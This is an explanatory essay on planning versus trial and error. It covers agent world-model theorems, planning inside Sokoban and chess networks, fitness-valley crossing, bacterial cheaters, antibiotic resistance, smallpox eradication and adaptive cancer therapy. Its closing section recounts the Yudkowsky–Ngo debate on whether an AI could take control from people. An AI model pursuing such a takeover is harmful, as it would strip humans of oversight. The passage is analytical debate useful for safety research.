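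The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and the door closes again after each attempt. An observer gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left first and succeed if the door then opens at most r times in ten pushes, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than r times. Its first turn shows which result it is betting on.

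| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 3. From this, an observer who knows nothing about the door can calculate that a push opens it between about 26% and 36% of the time. If the robot makes 100 pushes and switches at r = 30, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

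An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong point, but only close to the right one. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse bet meets this condition at r = 2 and r = 3 but not at r = 1 or r = 4, so the agent must switch at r = 2, 3 or 4.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

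Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a theoretical reason for this. His version of the theorem limits the agent's average shortfall over the bets, and allows it to fail badly at some of them. In one form of his bound,

average error ≤ 1.73 ÷ √n + 1.5 × average shortfall

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The shortfall term does not shrink, so an agent that falls 4% short on average could have an average error of 6 percentage points however deep its goals are. Other forms of the bound reduce this figure, but never below the shortfall itself.

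The probabilities are harder to infer from an agent that chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin at the door would succeed half the time at every bet, which is at least half as good as any agent could do, and its choices would reveal nothing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the threshold is a δ of one half. Below it, an agent that randomises still reveals the probabilities, though less precisely.

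For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also found simpler and more informative bets, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the robot would rather bet on the door opening once than on it failing to open four times in a row, but would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one opening. If it bets perfectly, the door must open between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

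### Which agents need no model?

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose kicking the door opens it 20% of the time. A robot whose goal is to open the door at the next step only has to know that pushing works better than kicking. It would behave the same way if pushing worked 90% of the time and kicking 5%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if the agent is perfect at every goal of this kind. The probabilities can be recovered from the longer bets because the robot has to compare totals over many attempts, and that comparison depends on how often pushing works.

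An agent with a single purpose may also lack a model, because the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many different goals. A thermostat has one target, and the Q-learner in the corridor had one reward. Richens and colleagues conclude, against Brooks, that a general agent needs a model. Herbert's only task was to collect cans, and their result is compatible with everything that controllers without models do well.

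A general agent with only moderately long goals can be very capable and still know almost nothing about rare events, such as unlikely accidents. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be wrong about its probability by up to 0.0045, more than four times the true value.

Coping with changes to the world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. Richens and Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose the state of a greenhouse includes both the temperature and the thermometer reading. An agent pursuing goals there needs only the transition probabilities, which describe how the two change together after each action. If the thermometer breaks, the agent also needs to know that the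 temperature drives the reading, which the transition probabilities alone usually don't show.

They do show what follows from taking an action, if choosing an action in that environment amounts to intervening. But Nayebi points out that they cannot in general answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Someone could know exactly how often pushes and kicks open the door and still not know whether a kick would have worked when a particular push failed.

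### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. This limitation is serious because an agent could win all the bets with a table that lists the value of r at which to switch for every combination of state, action and next state. For 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need 2,000 entries for each number of attempts. An observer could convert the entries into probabilities, but the table might not qualify as a model if the agent used it only to bet.

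Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot tell which state they are in. Even if all states look identical, an agent that does well on these goals must reveal the underlying probabilities. The agent first makes one informed choice and can then move at random, because random moves will eventually take it to the door often enough. It can also achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that it might fail if the agent had to hurry. The theorem also depends partly on goals that involve things the agent cannot observe, since even a perfect agent would not have to know the underlying world if its goals concerned only what it could observe.

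Nayebi avoids this by making the bets about future observations. An agent that does well on average must remember enough to distinguish pasts that lead to different predictions, wherever the difference matters enough to its bets. Wentworth reached a similar conclusion about the greenhouse regulator's memory, but his regulator had to make perfect decisions and Nayebi's agent doesn't. The agent still only has to make the distinctions that its tasks test.

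The best reason to expect a usable model is that the alternatives need too much memory. The table of switching points is enough for one family of bets, but Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that handles all of them could hardly store an answer for each, but it could store 2,000 probabilities and a method for planning with them. Hubinger and colleagues described this kind of compression. No theorem shows that training must find this solution, so researchers have looked inside trained networks.

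### Plans inside a network trained by reward

Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play it using only reward, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. Their main network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move.

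After a billion steps of training, the main network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A network designed to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84%. The main network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute but no new information. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

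Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so they concluded from these results that the network had many of the features of a planner. A critic could reply that a large collection of rules of thumb might behave the same way. It is harder for such rules to explain why the network did better with extra time, but applying them repeatedly might also improve its answers.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves inside a network of the same design, which they trained on 250 million steps. For each square of the grid, they tried to read from the network's internal activity the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted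 sum of the activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square.

These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the puzzle itself, so the network had computed the information. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole level as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network appeared to form an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one because the first was blocked. Forcing the network to wait five steps made the probes' predictions more accurate.

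A probe can detect information that the network never uses, which is the same difficulty as with the theorem. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the network's activity changed its behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They altered its activity on the short route to mean that the player would never step there, or never push a box from there, and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

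| Layer changed | Player takes long path | With random probes | Box takes long route | With random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes had widely varying results between probes, so some of them must have worked quite often. The differences are still large, and they show that the network uses this information to choose its moves. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, marking squares as "never" also changed the predictions for the rest of the route, as would happen if the network had made a new plan. This suggests that the marks did more than make the network avoid those squares.

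The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from individual examples. The arrows also show only what the player will do and where the boxes will go as a result, not what would happen after every possible action. Still, a network that can reroute a box around a wall must have learned something about how boxes move. This is fairly good evidence that training without a model can produce a planner.

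Its ability to plan appeared early. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit emerged within 70 million steps in a similar network. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

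Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Chess without a search program

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that played chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a search internally. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the judgments of a chess engine that searches, and the network played strong chess without explicit search.

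Whether such a network plans depends partly on the definition. Guez and colleagues had already considered a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and thought it odd to deny that it plans merely because of how it works inside. That view seems too generous if planning means predicting the results of several actions. A network could in principle recognise good positions without working through any sequence of moves, so strong play alone cannot show whether it plans. Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside a chess network in 2024. According to Bush and colleagues, they found evidence that it looks ahead but did not examine whether it has a broader ability to plan.

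### Agents evolved without a goal

The Sokoban and chess networks learned from scores that people had chosen. Brains evolved without such scores. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations that try to recreate that condition, by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Small neural networks control agents on a grid, and the agents need food and water to survive and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parents' networks with random mutations, and nothing else changes the networks. One of the simulated worlds has 10,000 agents on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares.

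Where food and water lay far apart, agents with better senses reliably evolved to travel between them. Some had an internal compass and made long trips from the sea onto land and back. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished, either because of early accidents or because mutations that were harmful in the long run spread. Large populations could recover from such setbacks, as the mathematics of natural selection would suggest.

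The long trips might not need a model, even though they look planned. An agent could head inland by compass when it is short of food and head back when it is short of water, without representing where either is. John reports only how the agents behave. To find out whether they have evolved anything like a map, someone would have to examine their networks and change the activity inside them, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban-playing agent.

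## What can a planner do that trial and error cannot?

The evolved agents may manage their trips between sea and land without a map because their ancestors made the same kind of trip for many generations. A planner has a clearer advantage when a good result requires a loss first, when a danger is new, or when there is only one attempt.

### Improvements that begin with a loss

A chess player may give up a queen to force checkmate three moves later. A player who accepted only moves that improved the position immediately would never make that sacrifice. Natural selection has the same difficulty when a useful change needs two mutations and each is useless or harmful alone. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape, so they call the intermediate stage a fitness valley if the first mutation is harmful, or a plateau if it is neutral.

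Populations can still get across, and Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long it takes without sexual reproduction. Suppose the first mutation has no effect, and the second, in a cell that already has the first, raises fitness by s. Most cells with the first mutation soon have no living descendants. But with a probability of about 1/T, a cell's descendants last for T generations by luck, and by then there are about T of them. Over its whole history such a line contains about T² cells, and the second mutation could occur in any of them. If it occurs with probability μ per cell, and the improved type then survives its own risky early generations with a probability of about s, the line will probably succeed once T² reaches 1/(μs). Only about one line in T lasts that long, so

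chance that a first mutation leads to the improved type ≈ √(μs)

Suppose each of two mutations has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and together they give a 1% advantage. The chance that a given first mutation leads to an established pair is then 1 in 100,000. In a population of 10 million, a first mutation occurs about every ten generations, so the improved type should establish itself within about a million generations. For bacteria that divide six or seven times a day, that is roughly 400 years. If both mutations had to occur in the same cell at the same moment, the wait would be 100 billion generations.

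Even a small loss of fitness makes the crossing much slower. If the first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction δ, its line does not grow much beyond 1/δ cells, and the chance of success drops to about μs/δ. With δ at 1%, the wait in this example goes from a million generations to a billion.

In populations smaller than about 1/√(μs), or 100,000 individuals here, a harmless first mutation usually has to spread through the whole population by chance before the second is likely to occur. This takes about 1/μ generations, or 100 million, which is about a hundred times longer than the population of 10 million takes.

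Recombination can speed up the crossing of a fitness valley by bringing mutations together, but it can also separate them again. In *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) found that a little recombination can shorten the crossing time by several orders of magnitude. When recombination is frequent and the first step substantially reduces fitness, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population in effect never crosses.

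A population can also miss a better adaptation across a fitness valley by taking an easier improvement nearby. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) found that populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate improvement, even when it led to a dead end. Smaller and larger populations crossed the valley more often.

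Valley crossing does happen in real populations. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) mentions cases in cancers, microbes and pandemic waves where a second mutation made up for a harmful first one. But as Weissman and colleagues admit, biologists know too little about typical fitness landscapes to say how often evolution crosses valleys.

A planner can deliberately take a harmful first step, because it can evaluate that step together with the next before taking either. This helps only if its model describes how the steps interact. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, which allows some 14 million single-letter changes and nearly 100 trillion pairs of them. A planner that had to check every pair would make little progress, and one whose model treated each mutation separately would reject the first step, just as selection does.

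### Populations that destroy themselves

Selection depends on which individuals reproduce most now, so it can favour a variant whose spread will ruin the whole population. This can happen in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into hardy spores. Some strains, called cheaters, form few spores by themselves but more than their share in a mixed group.

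Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheaters with normal cells and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, germination and growth. The outcome depended on the strain of cheater. Some persisted at high frequency and did little damage. Some caused a severe crash but survived it, and others died out, leaving the normal cells. In the worst cases, the whole population went extinct.

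Selection can favor cheaters in every cycle until the population collapses. Suppose cheaters start at 1% of the population and each leaves twice as many spores as a normal cell in every cycle. The ratio of cheaters to normal cells doubles each cycle, so cheaters make up 56% after seven cycles and 91% after ten. If a fruiting body needs at least 10% normal cells, the group then fails to form one and all the cells die. A planner that could calculate ten cycles ahead would foresee the collapse, but would also need a way to stop the cheaters to prevent it.

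*Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* describes a *Myxococcus* cheater that differed from its normal ancestor by 14 mutations and had lost the ability to form spores normally. After the cheaters caused a population crash, a descendant appeared in which one further mutation, a change to a single DNA letter, restored spore formation. The researchers named it "phoenix". The mutation had not been stored in advance, and a population without it at the right moment would have died out.

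Such collapses are hard to demonstrate in the closed flasks that laboratories usually use to grow bacteria, because cheaters can stop growth there but don't remove existing cells. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) used a chemostat, a vessel with a steady flow of fresh medium in and old culture out. At their flow rate, a population that stopped growing would halve about every six hours. They fed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the bacteria can use only after some cells use resources to make and release enzymes that digest it. Normal cells alone maintained a dense population, but it collapsed after they added mutants that didn't make the enzymes.

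It is unclear how often populations cause their own extinction in nature. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* (2019) notes that many ecological models predict such extinctions, but few researchers have looked for them in real populations. The evidence is also biased, because populations that destroyed themselves are no longer around to observe. Many cooperative species have defences against cheaters, such as toxins that harm them or enzymes that stay close to the cells that made them. Rankin and Bargum (2007) treat how often species escape extinction this way as a central open question.

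Planners also ruin resources that they depend on. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. Government scientists had estimated the stock's size every year, but their estimates were too high. Planners can avoid a disaster that has never happened before, but only if their forecast is roughly right and people act on it.

### Tasks that allow one attempt

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 1,000 and each individual makes one attempt, a population of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, while a single individual has a 0.1% chance. Selection can then raise p, but only in later generations, and only if they face the same task.

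In 2012, NASA landed the rover Curiosity on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering rocket stage. The engineers could not rehearse the complete landing on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times as strong and the air is far thicker. They also couldn't correct it from the ground, because the descent took seven minutes and a radio signal took fourteen to travel between the planets. Instead, they tested parts of the system separately and used simulations to combine what they had learned. Most of the failures therefore happened in simulations or ground tests, and the landing worked the first time.

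A planner that makes only one attempt depends on its model being right. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and the navigation team read the figures as newton-seconds. The figures were therefore wrong by a factor of 4.45, and the spacecraft flew too low into the atmosphere. A population of varied attempts would have been better protected against such a mistake, because some of them would have been wrong in other ways.

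Animals perform some dangerous tasks only once in their lives. Barnacle goose chicks leap from cliff ledges soon after hatching, long before they can fly, and many survive. A chick has never practised the jump, but it descends from many generations of birds that survived it. This is evidence that past selection can substitute for rehearsal.

### Can past selection stand in for foresight?

Besides fitting organisms to past conditions, selection might shape how they vary, so that their random mutations tend to be useful when conditions change. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability, and they have disagreed about whether selection, which acts only on present effects, can improve it.

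*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) simulated this with evolving logic circuits. Each circuit had four inputs, and its fitness was the share of input combinations for which it gave the right output. One goal was to output a 1 if the first two inputs differed or the last two did. In some populations the goal changed slightly every 20 generations, for example from "the first two differ" to "the first two match", while in others it stayed the same.

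Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals evolved circuits that could switch between goals with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits that evolved in an unchanging environment took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the new goal. The switching circuits had a separate part for each subgoal, and a random mutation at one of a few positions in the genome could convert a whole part from one function to the other.

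This readiness extended to some new goals. Parter and colleagues mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and gave them a goal that neither had evolved under. When the goal was a new combination of old subgoals, descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of runs. They took over in about 70% when one subgoal was entirely new, but in only half when the goal was a random function. The results were weaker in simulations of folding RNA molecules, where populations from changing environments did better at new combinations in about 68% of runs but had no significant advantage when a subgoal was new.

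Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry compared this with learning in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). A student who has worked through many problems can solve a new one of the same type without having foreseen it. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) extends the comparison by treating failures of evolvability as a form of overfitting, in which a learner fits its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Conditions that reduce overfitting in machine learning, such as noise and a preference for simple solutions, also made simulated organisms better at adapting to new environments.

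The comparison is convincing, and it also indicates where evolved readiness will fail, because a learner generalises only to cases that resemble its examples in the right way. Readiness also took extra parts, so the flexible circuits were larger than their current goal required. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and added a slight preference for small circuits, most of the readiness disappeared within a few tens of generations. A planner that expected the goal to change again could have kept the extra parts, but selection removed them because they were no longer useful.

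Real bacteria can evolve such readiness too. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can form a mat on the surface of its liquid by producing cellulose. They required lineages to alternate between a type that made cellulose and a type that didn't. Each round started from a single cell, so the next switch always needed a new mutation. A copy of a surviving lineage replaced any lineage that failed to produce the required type in time. The experiment lasted three years and had four groups of eight lineages.

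In one group, successive lineages switched through 548 mutations in 84 genes, and many of these routes were dead ends. Increasingly, the mutations occurred in one gene that helps to control cellulose production, especially in a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters garbles everything after it and disables the gene. Removing the copy repairs the gene. Repeats also make the copying machinery slip more often, which adds or removes further copies. By the end, mutations of this kind were about 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as they had been in the ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome had not changed.

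The share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. A lineage's chance of surviving ten switches is 5% at a constant extinction rate of 26%, and 35% at a constant rate of 10%. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* quotes Rainey as saying that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". Rainey is right to say "appears", because the hypermutable gene makes either switch likely at any time, whether or not a switch is about to be useful.

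Getting there also took many failures. Two other groups survived by raising the mutation rate across their entire genome more than 300-fold, which helps with many kinds of challenge but also produces many harmful mutations. The fourth group died out at the 48th switch. Barnett and colleagues think all four would have gone extinct early if survivors had not replaced the lineages that failed.

So past selection can substitute for foresight when the same challenges keep returning, they return before the readiness decays, and enough lineages survive the early rounds. For a new kind of challenge, more mutation may be the only help available. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) found that populations of self-copying programs evolved patterns of mutation that let them adapt rapidly to environments their ancestors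 had met, as well as higher mutation rates that helped them in completely new environments.

### Antibiotics against bacteria

Medicine sets planners against evolving populations, and bacteria have done very well against antibiotics. In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues made the evolution of resistance visible with the "megaplate", a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, filled with jelly in which *E. coli* could swim. The outer bands contained no drug, and the dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim rose in steps towards the middle. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they could not tolerate. After a pause, a mutant at the boundary began to grow into the next band, and its descendants spread to the next boundary. In about ten days the bacteria had colonised the middle, where the dose was about 1,000 times what the starting strain could survive.

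No cell on the outer bands could have lived in the middle. The bacteria got there because each band favored a modest increase in resistance, much as Dawkins's program favored each correct letter. The cells at the front were not always the most resistant. Some highly resistant mutants were trapped behind less resistant relatives that had reached the fresh jelly first.

Outside the laboratory, bacteria also acquire resistance genes from each other, some of them far older than medicine. In 2011 researchers reported resistance genes in DNA from 30,000-year-old permafrost. Fungi and soil bacteria were making antibiotics long before people were, so selection had already favored resistance to many of the chemicals that drug companies later sold. Past selection helped bacteria survive these new medicines because the medicines were similar enough to chemicals that bacteria had met before.

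The Global Burden of Disease collaboration estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if their bacterial infections had not been resistant to drugs. It also estimated that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year, and forecast that resistance would cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050. In 2025 the World Health Organization reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics.

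Planners foresaw antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that too small a dose could breed resistant microbes. But only many separate doctors, patients and farmers could have acted on the warning, and each of them gained by using a drug now and bore only a tiny part of the later harm. The planners therefore had the same difficulty as the *Myxococcus* cells. Someone with an accurate model can control an outcome only if they also control enough of the actions that affect it.

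### Smallpox and malaria

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest success of planning. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox relied on mass vaccination. If one case infects R others on average in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the people are immune. For smallpox, R was around 5, so vaccinators had to reach about 80% of the population, and even that was sometimes not enough in crowded areas. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege didn't have enough vaccine for this. He had missionaries report cases by radio, and his team vaccinated around each outbreak and in the places where infected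 people were likely to travel next. Foege later wrote that they had tried to work out what they would do if they were the virus. The outbreaks stopped although fewer than half the people in the region had been vaccinated.

The virus could not plan a response. Its spread depended on whom sick people happened to meet, and no strain could reach a village early because vaccinators were on their way. Resistance to the vaccine was also hard to evolve. David Kennedy and Andrew Read argued in 2017 that pathogens evolve resistance to vaccines far less often than to drugs because vaccines usually work before the pathogen has multiplied and provoke immune responses to many of its parts. Acting early leaves fewer trials in which a resistant mutant could arise, and when the immune system targets many parts, a mutation that changes only one of them gives the pathogen little advantage.

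The biology of smallpox also helped the campaign. The virus infected only people, so it could not persist in animals, and its rash made cases easy to find. A new round of infection took about two weeks, which left time to vaccinate people whom a patient had just exposed. Between 1967 and 1977, the virus went through only about 260 rounds of transmission, while *E. coli* in good conditions can go through 260 generations in under four days.

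The same organisation also launched a plan to eradicate malaria in 1955, which relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, malaria parasites evolved resistance to the drug chloroquine, and the organisation gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Lack of money and weak health services contributed. But the plan also had to be carried out for years against organisms that breed fast and benefit from every small increase in resistance, and the organisation did not change it quickly enough as they evolved.

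### Treating a tumour as an opponent

Cancer cells mutate and compete, so a tumour evolves inside the patient. Drugs often shrink it at first, but resistant cells then take over. Kateřina Staňková and colleagues analysed treatment as a game in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (2019). The doctor can anticipate how the tumour will respond to a drug, but the tumour cannot adapt to a drug it has not yet been exposed to. The doctor also moves first. Staňková and colleagues think standard treatment wastes both advantages, because it repeats the same drug at the highest tolerable dose and changes only when the tumour grows again.

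Adaptive therapy tries to use the advantages. The idea is to stop treatment while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that they compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. In the simplest model,

growth rate of resistant cells = r × (1 − size of tumour ÷ largest size the tissue can support)

where r is their growth rate with no competition. Suppose resistant cells double every month when they have the tissue to themselves. If the doctor lets the tumour vary between 40% and 80% of its largest possible size, their growth runs at about 40% of full speed, and they double every two and a half months. A thousandfold increase takes about 25 months instead of 10.

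The calculation also shows when the method should fail. In a tumour that fills only a tenth of the available space, resistant cells grow at 90% of full speed, so preserving the sensitive cells does little to slow them. Keeping more cancer cells alive also creates more chances for new resistant mutations, and the tumour may spread or cause pain.

Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues tried the method in men with advanced prostate cancer who were taking abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of male hormones. They used PSA, a protein in the blood, to estimate the size of the tumour. Each man took the drug until his PSA had fallen to half its starting level, stopped until it had returned to the starting level, and then began again. Their first report, in 2017, covered 11 men. The cancer had progressed in only one of them, and the group had used less than half the standard amount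 of the drug. By 2022 the trial had 17 men. Their median time to progression was 33.5 months, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men on continuous treatment, and their median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3.

These differences are striking, but the trial did not assign the men to the two treatments at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The trial was also very small and admitted only men whose PSA had already dropped by half on abiraterone. Progression is hard to compare when one treatment includes planned rises in PSA. Hitesh Mistry criticised the trial's reporting and analysis in 2021. The results are a better reason to run larger trials than to change treatment.

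An earlier randomised trial gives another reason for caution. Maha Hussain and colleagues reported in 2013 on 1,535 men with metastatic prostate cancer who received hormone treatment either continuously or with breaks. Median survival was 5.8 years with continuous treatment and 5.1 years with breaks, and the trial could not rule out that the breaks did harm. Supporters of adaptive therapy reply that the men first had seven months of uninterrupted treatment, which would have killed most of the sensitive cells that adaptive therapy relies on. This is reasonable, but only a randomised trial can test it. One such trial, ANZadapt, was designed to compare adaptive with continuous treatment in 168 men.

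The treatment rule contains no forecast. Like a thermostat, it stops the drug when PSA falls to half its starting level and restarts it when PSA returns to that level, and a nurse could follow it without knowing why it might work. The researchers relied on a prediction when they chose the rule. They expected that killing as many cells as possible would leave the resistant ones without competitors, and feedback from one patient's PSA could not have revealed this until it was too late for him.

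### Taking away the easy steps

Planners do best against evolving opponents when they can make every partial solution useless. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and 1 in 100 million is resistant to a given drug. Then about ten resistant cells are already present before the first dose. If a second drug works in a different way and resistance to it is equally rare and independent, the expected number of cells that resist both is

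10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

or one such cell in every ten million patients. A cell that resists only one of the drugs gains nothing, because the other kills it. The doctor has in effect put a deep fitness valley around the bacteria. British researchers reported in 1950 that resistance to streptomycin was much rarer in tuberculosis patients who took a second drug with it, and doctors still treat tuberculosis with combinations.

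The valley disappears if a patient stops taking one of the drugs, or if one of them fails to reach part of the lungs. A bacterium resistant to the remaining drug then has an immediate advantage, and its descendants can acquire resistance to the other drug later. Bacteria on the megaplate also evolved resistance through a series of manageable steps. A planner who uses one drug at a time and replaces each one when it fails lets bacteria evolve resistance in a similar way.

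Trial and error can also be faster than planning. Ten surviving bacteria can become a billion again in 27 doublings, which takes about nine hours if they divide every 20 minutes. A new antibiotic typically takes more than ten years to develop. A planner can make up for this difference only by acting before the resistant cells multiply, which requires a model good enough to predict which cells those will be.

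The two sides also differ in how much loss they can survive. In the example with one drug, treatment kills 99,999,999 bacteria out of every 100 million and the population still recovers. The patient has one life, so the doctor cannot try several treatments from the same starting point and keep the best. A tumour normally dies with the patient it kills, so it cannot repeat its success in another, although a few cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils pass between animals and have outlived their first hosts. Doctors can use what they learn from one patient to treat the next, and they need to because their models of tumours are still crude. Clinical trials are therefore a form of trial and error, although people choose what to try and can stop a trial when they expect it to do harm.

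## Would an AI with little abstract reasoning be safe?

Abstract reasoning means drawing conclusions about unfamiliar situations from general concepts. Bacteria cannot do this, yet they have caused many deaths by evolving resistance to antibiotics. So an AI system wouldn't need abstract reasoning to do great harm. It is less clear whether it would need such reasoning to take control from people, who can plan against it.

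Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about this in two long text conversations in September 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on aligning very capable AI systems, or getting them to do what their makers intend. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated. Ngo agreed that arbitrarily capable systems would be very hard to align, but he hoped that AI systems would become good enough at research to do most of the alignment work before any of them became dangerous.

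### Skills that training never rewards

Ngo thought AI systems could come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining worse at pursuing goals in it. Our ancestors had to survive and compete for influence in their tribes, and selection hardly ever favored skill at science. An AI trained on scientific problems would instead be rewarded for doing science, and rarely for surviving or gaining influence. Ngo therefore expected it to be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein was than to build one equally good at taking over the world.

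He also pointed to a "genomic bottleneck". Parents cannot use their genes to pass on what they have learned, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours a general ability to learn. A neural network keeps what it learned in training, so it may need that ability less.

Ngo imagined an agent whose developers train it on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the data, but when they run it for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lost coherence in long texts. Ngo thought long-term memory was a specific skill, which the agent would lack because its training never rewarded it. He thought the same of self-awareness, since an AI that only answers questions gains little from knowing that it is an AI in training.

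Yudkowsky replied that skills are hard to separate. It would be hard to train a system to drive red cars very well without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common. He gave human history as evidence. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same genes later enabled people to fly into space and build nuclear power stations, although neither ability had ever helped an ancestor reproduce.

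Yudkowsky also thought that science has more in common with seizing power than Ngo allowed. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and looks for an experiment whose results would distinguish between them, which is a search for actions with particular consequences. Mathematics involves less of this. He thought a machine might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a very large search with memorised patterns of proof, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would also be safer than one that designed its own experiments.

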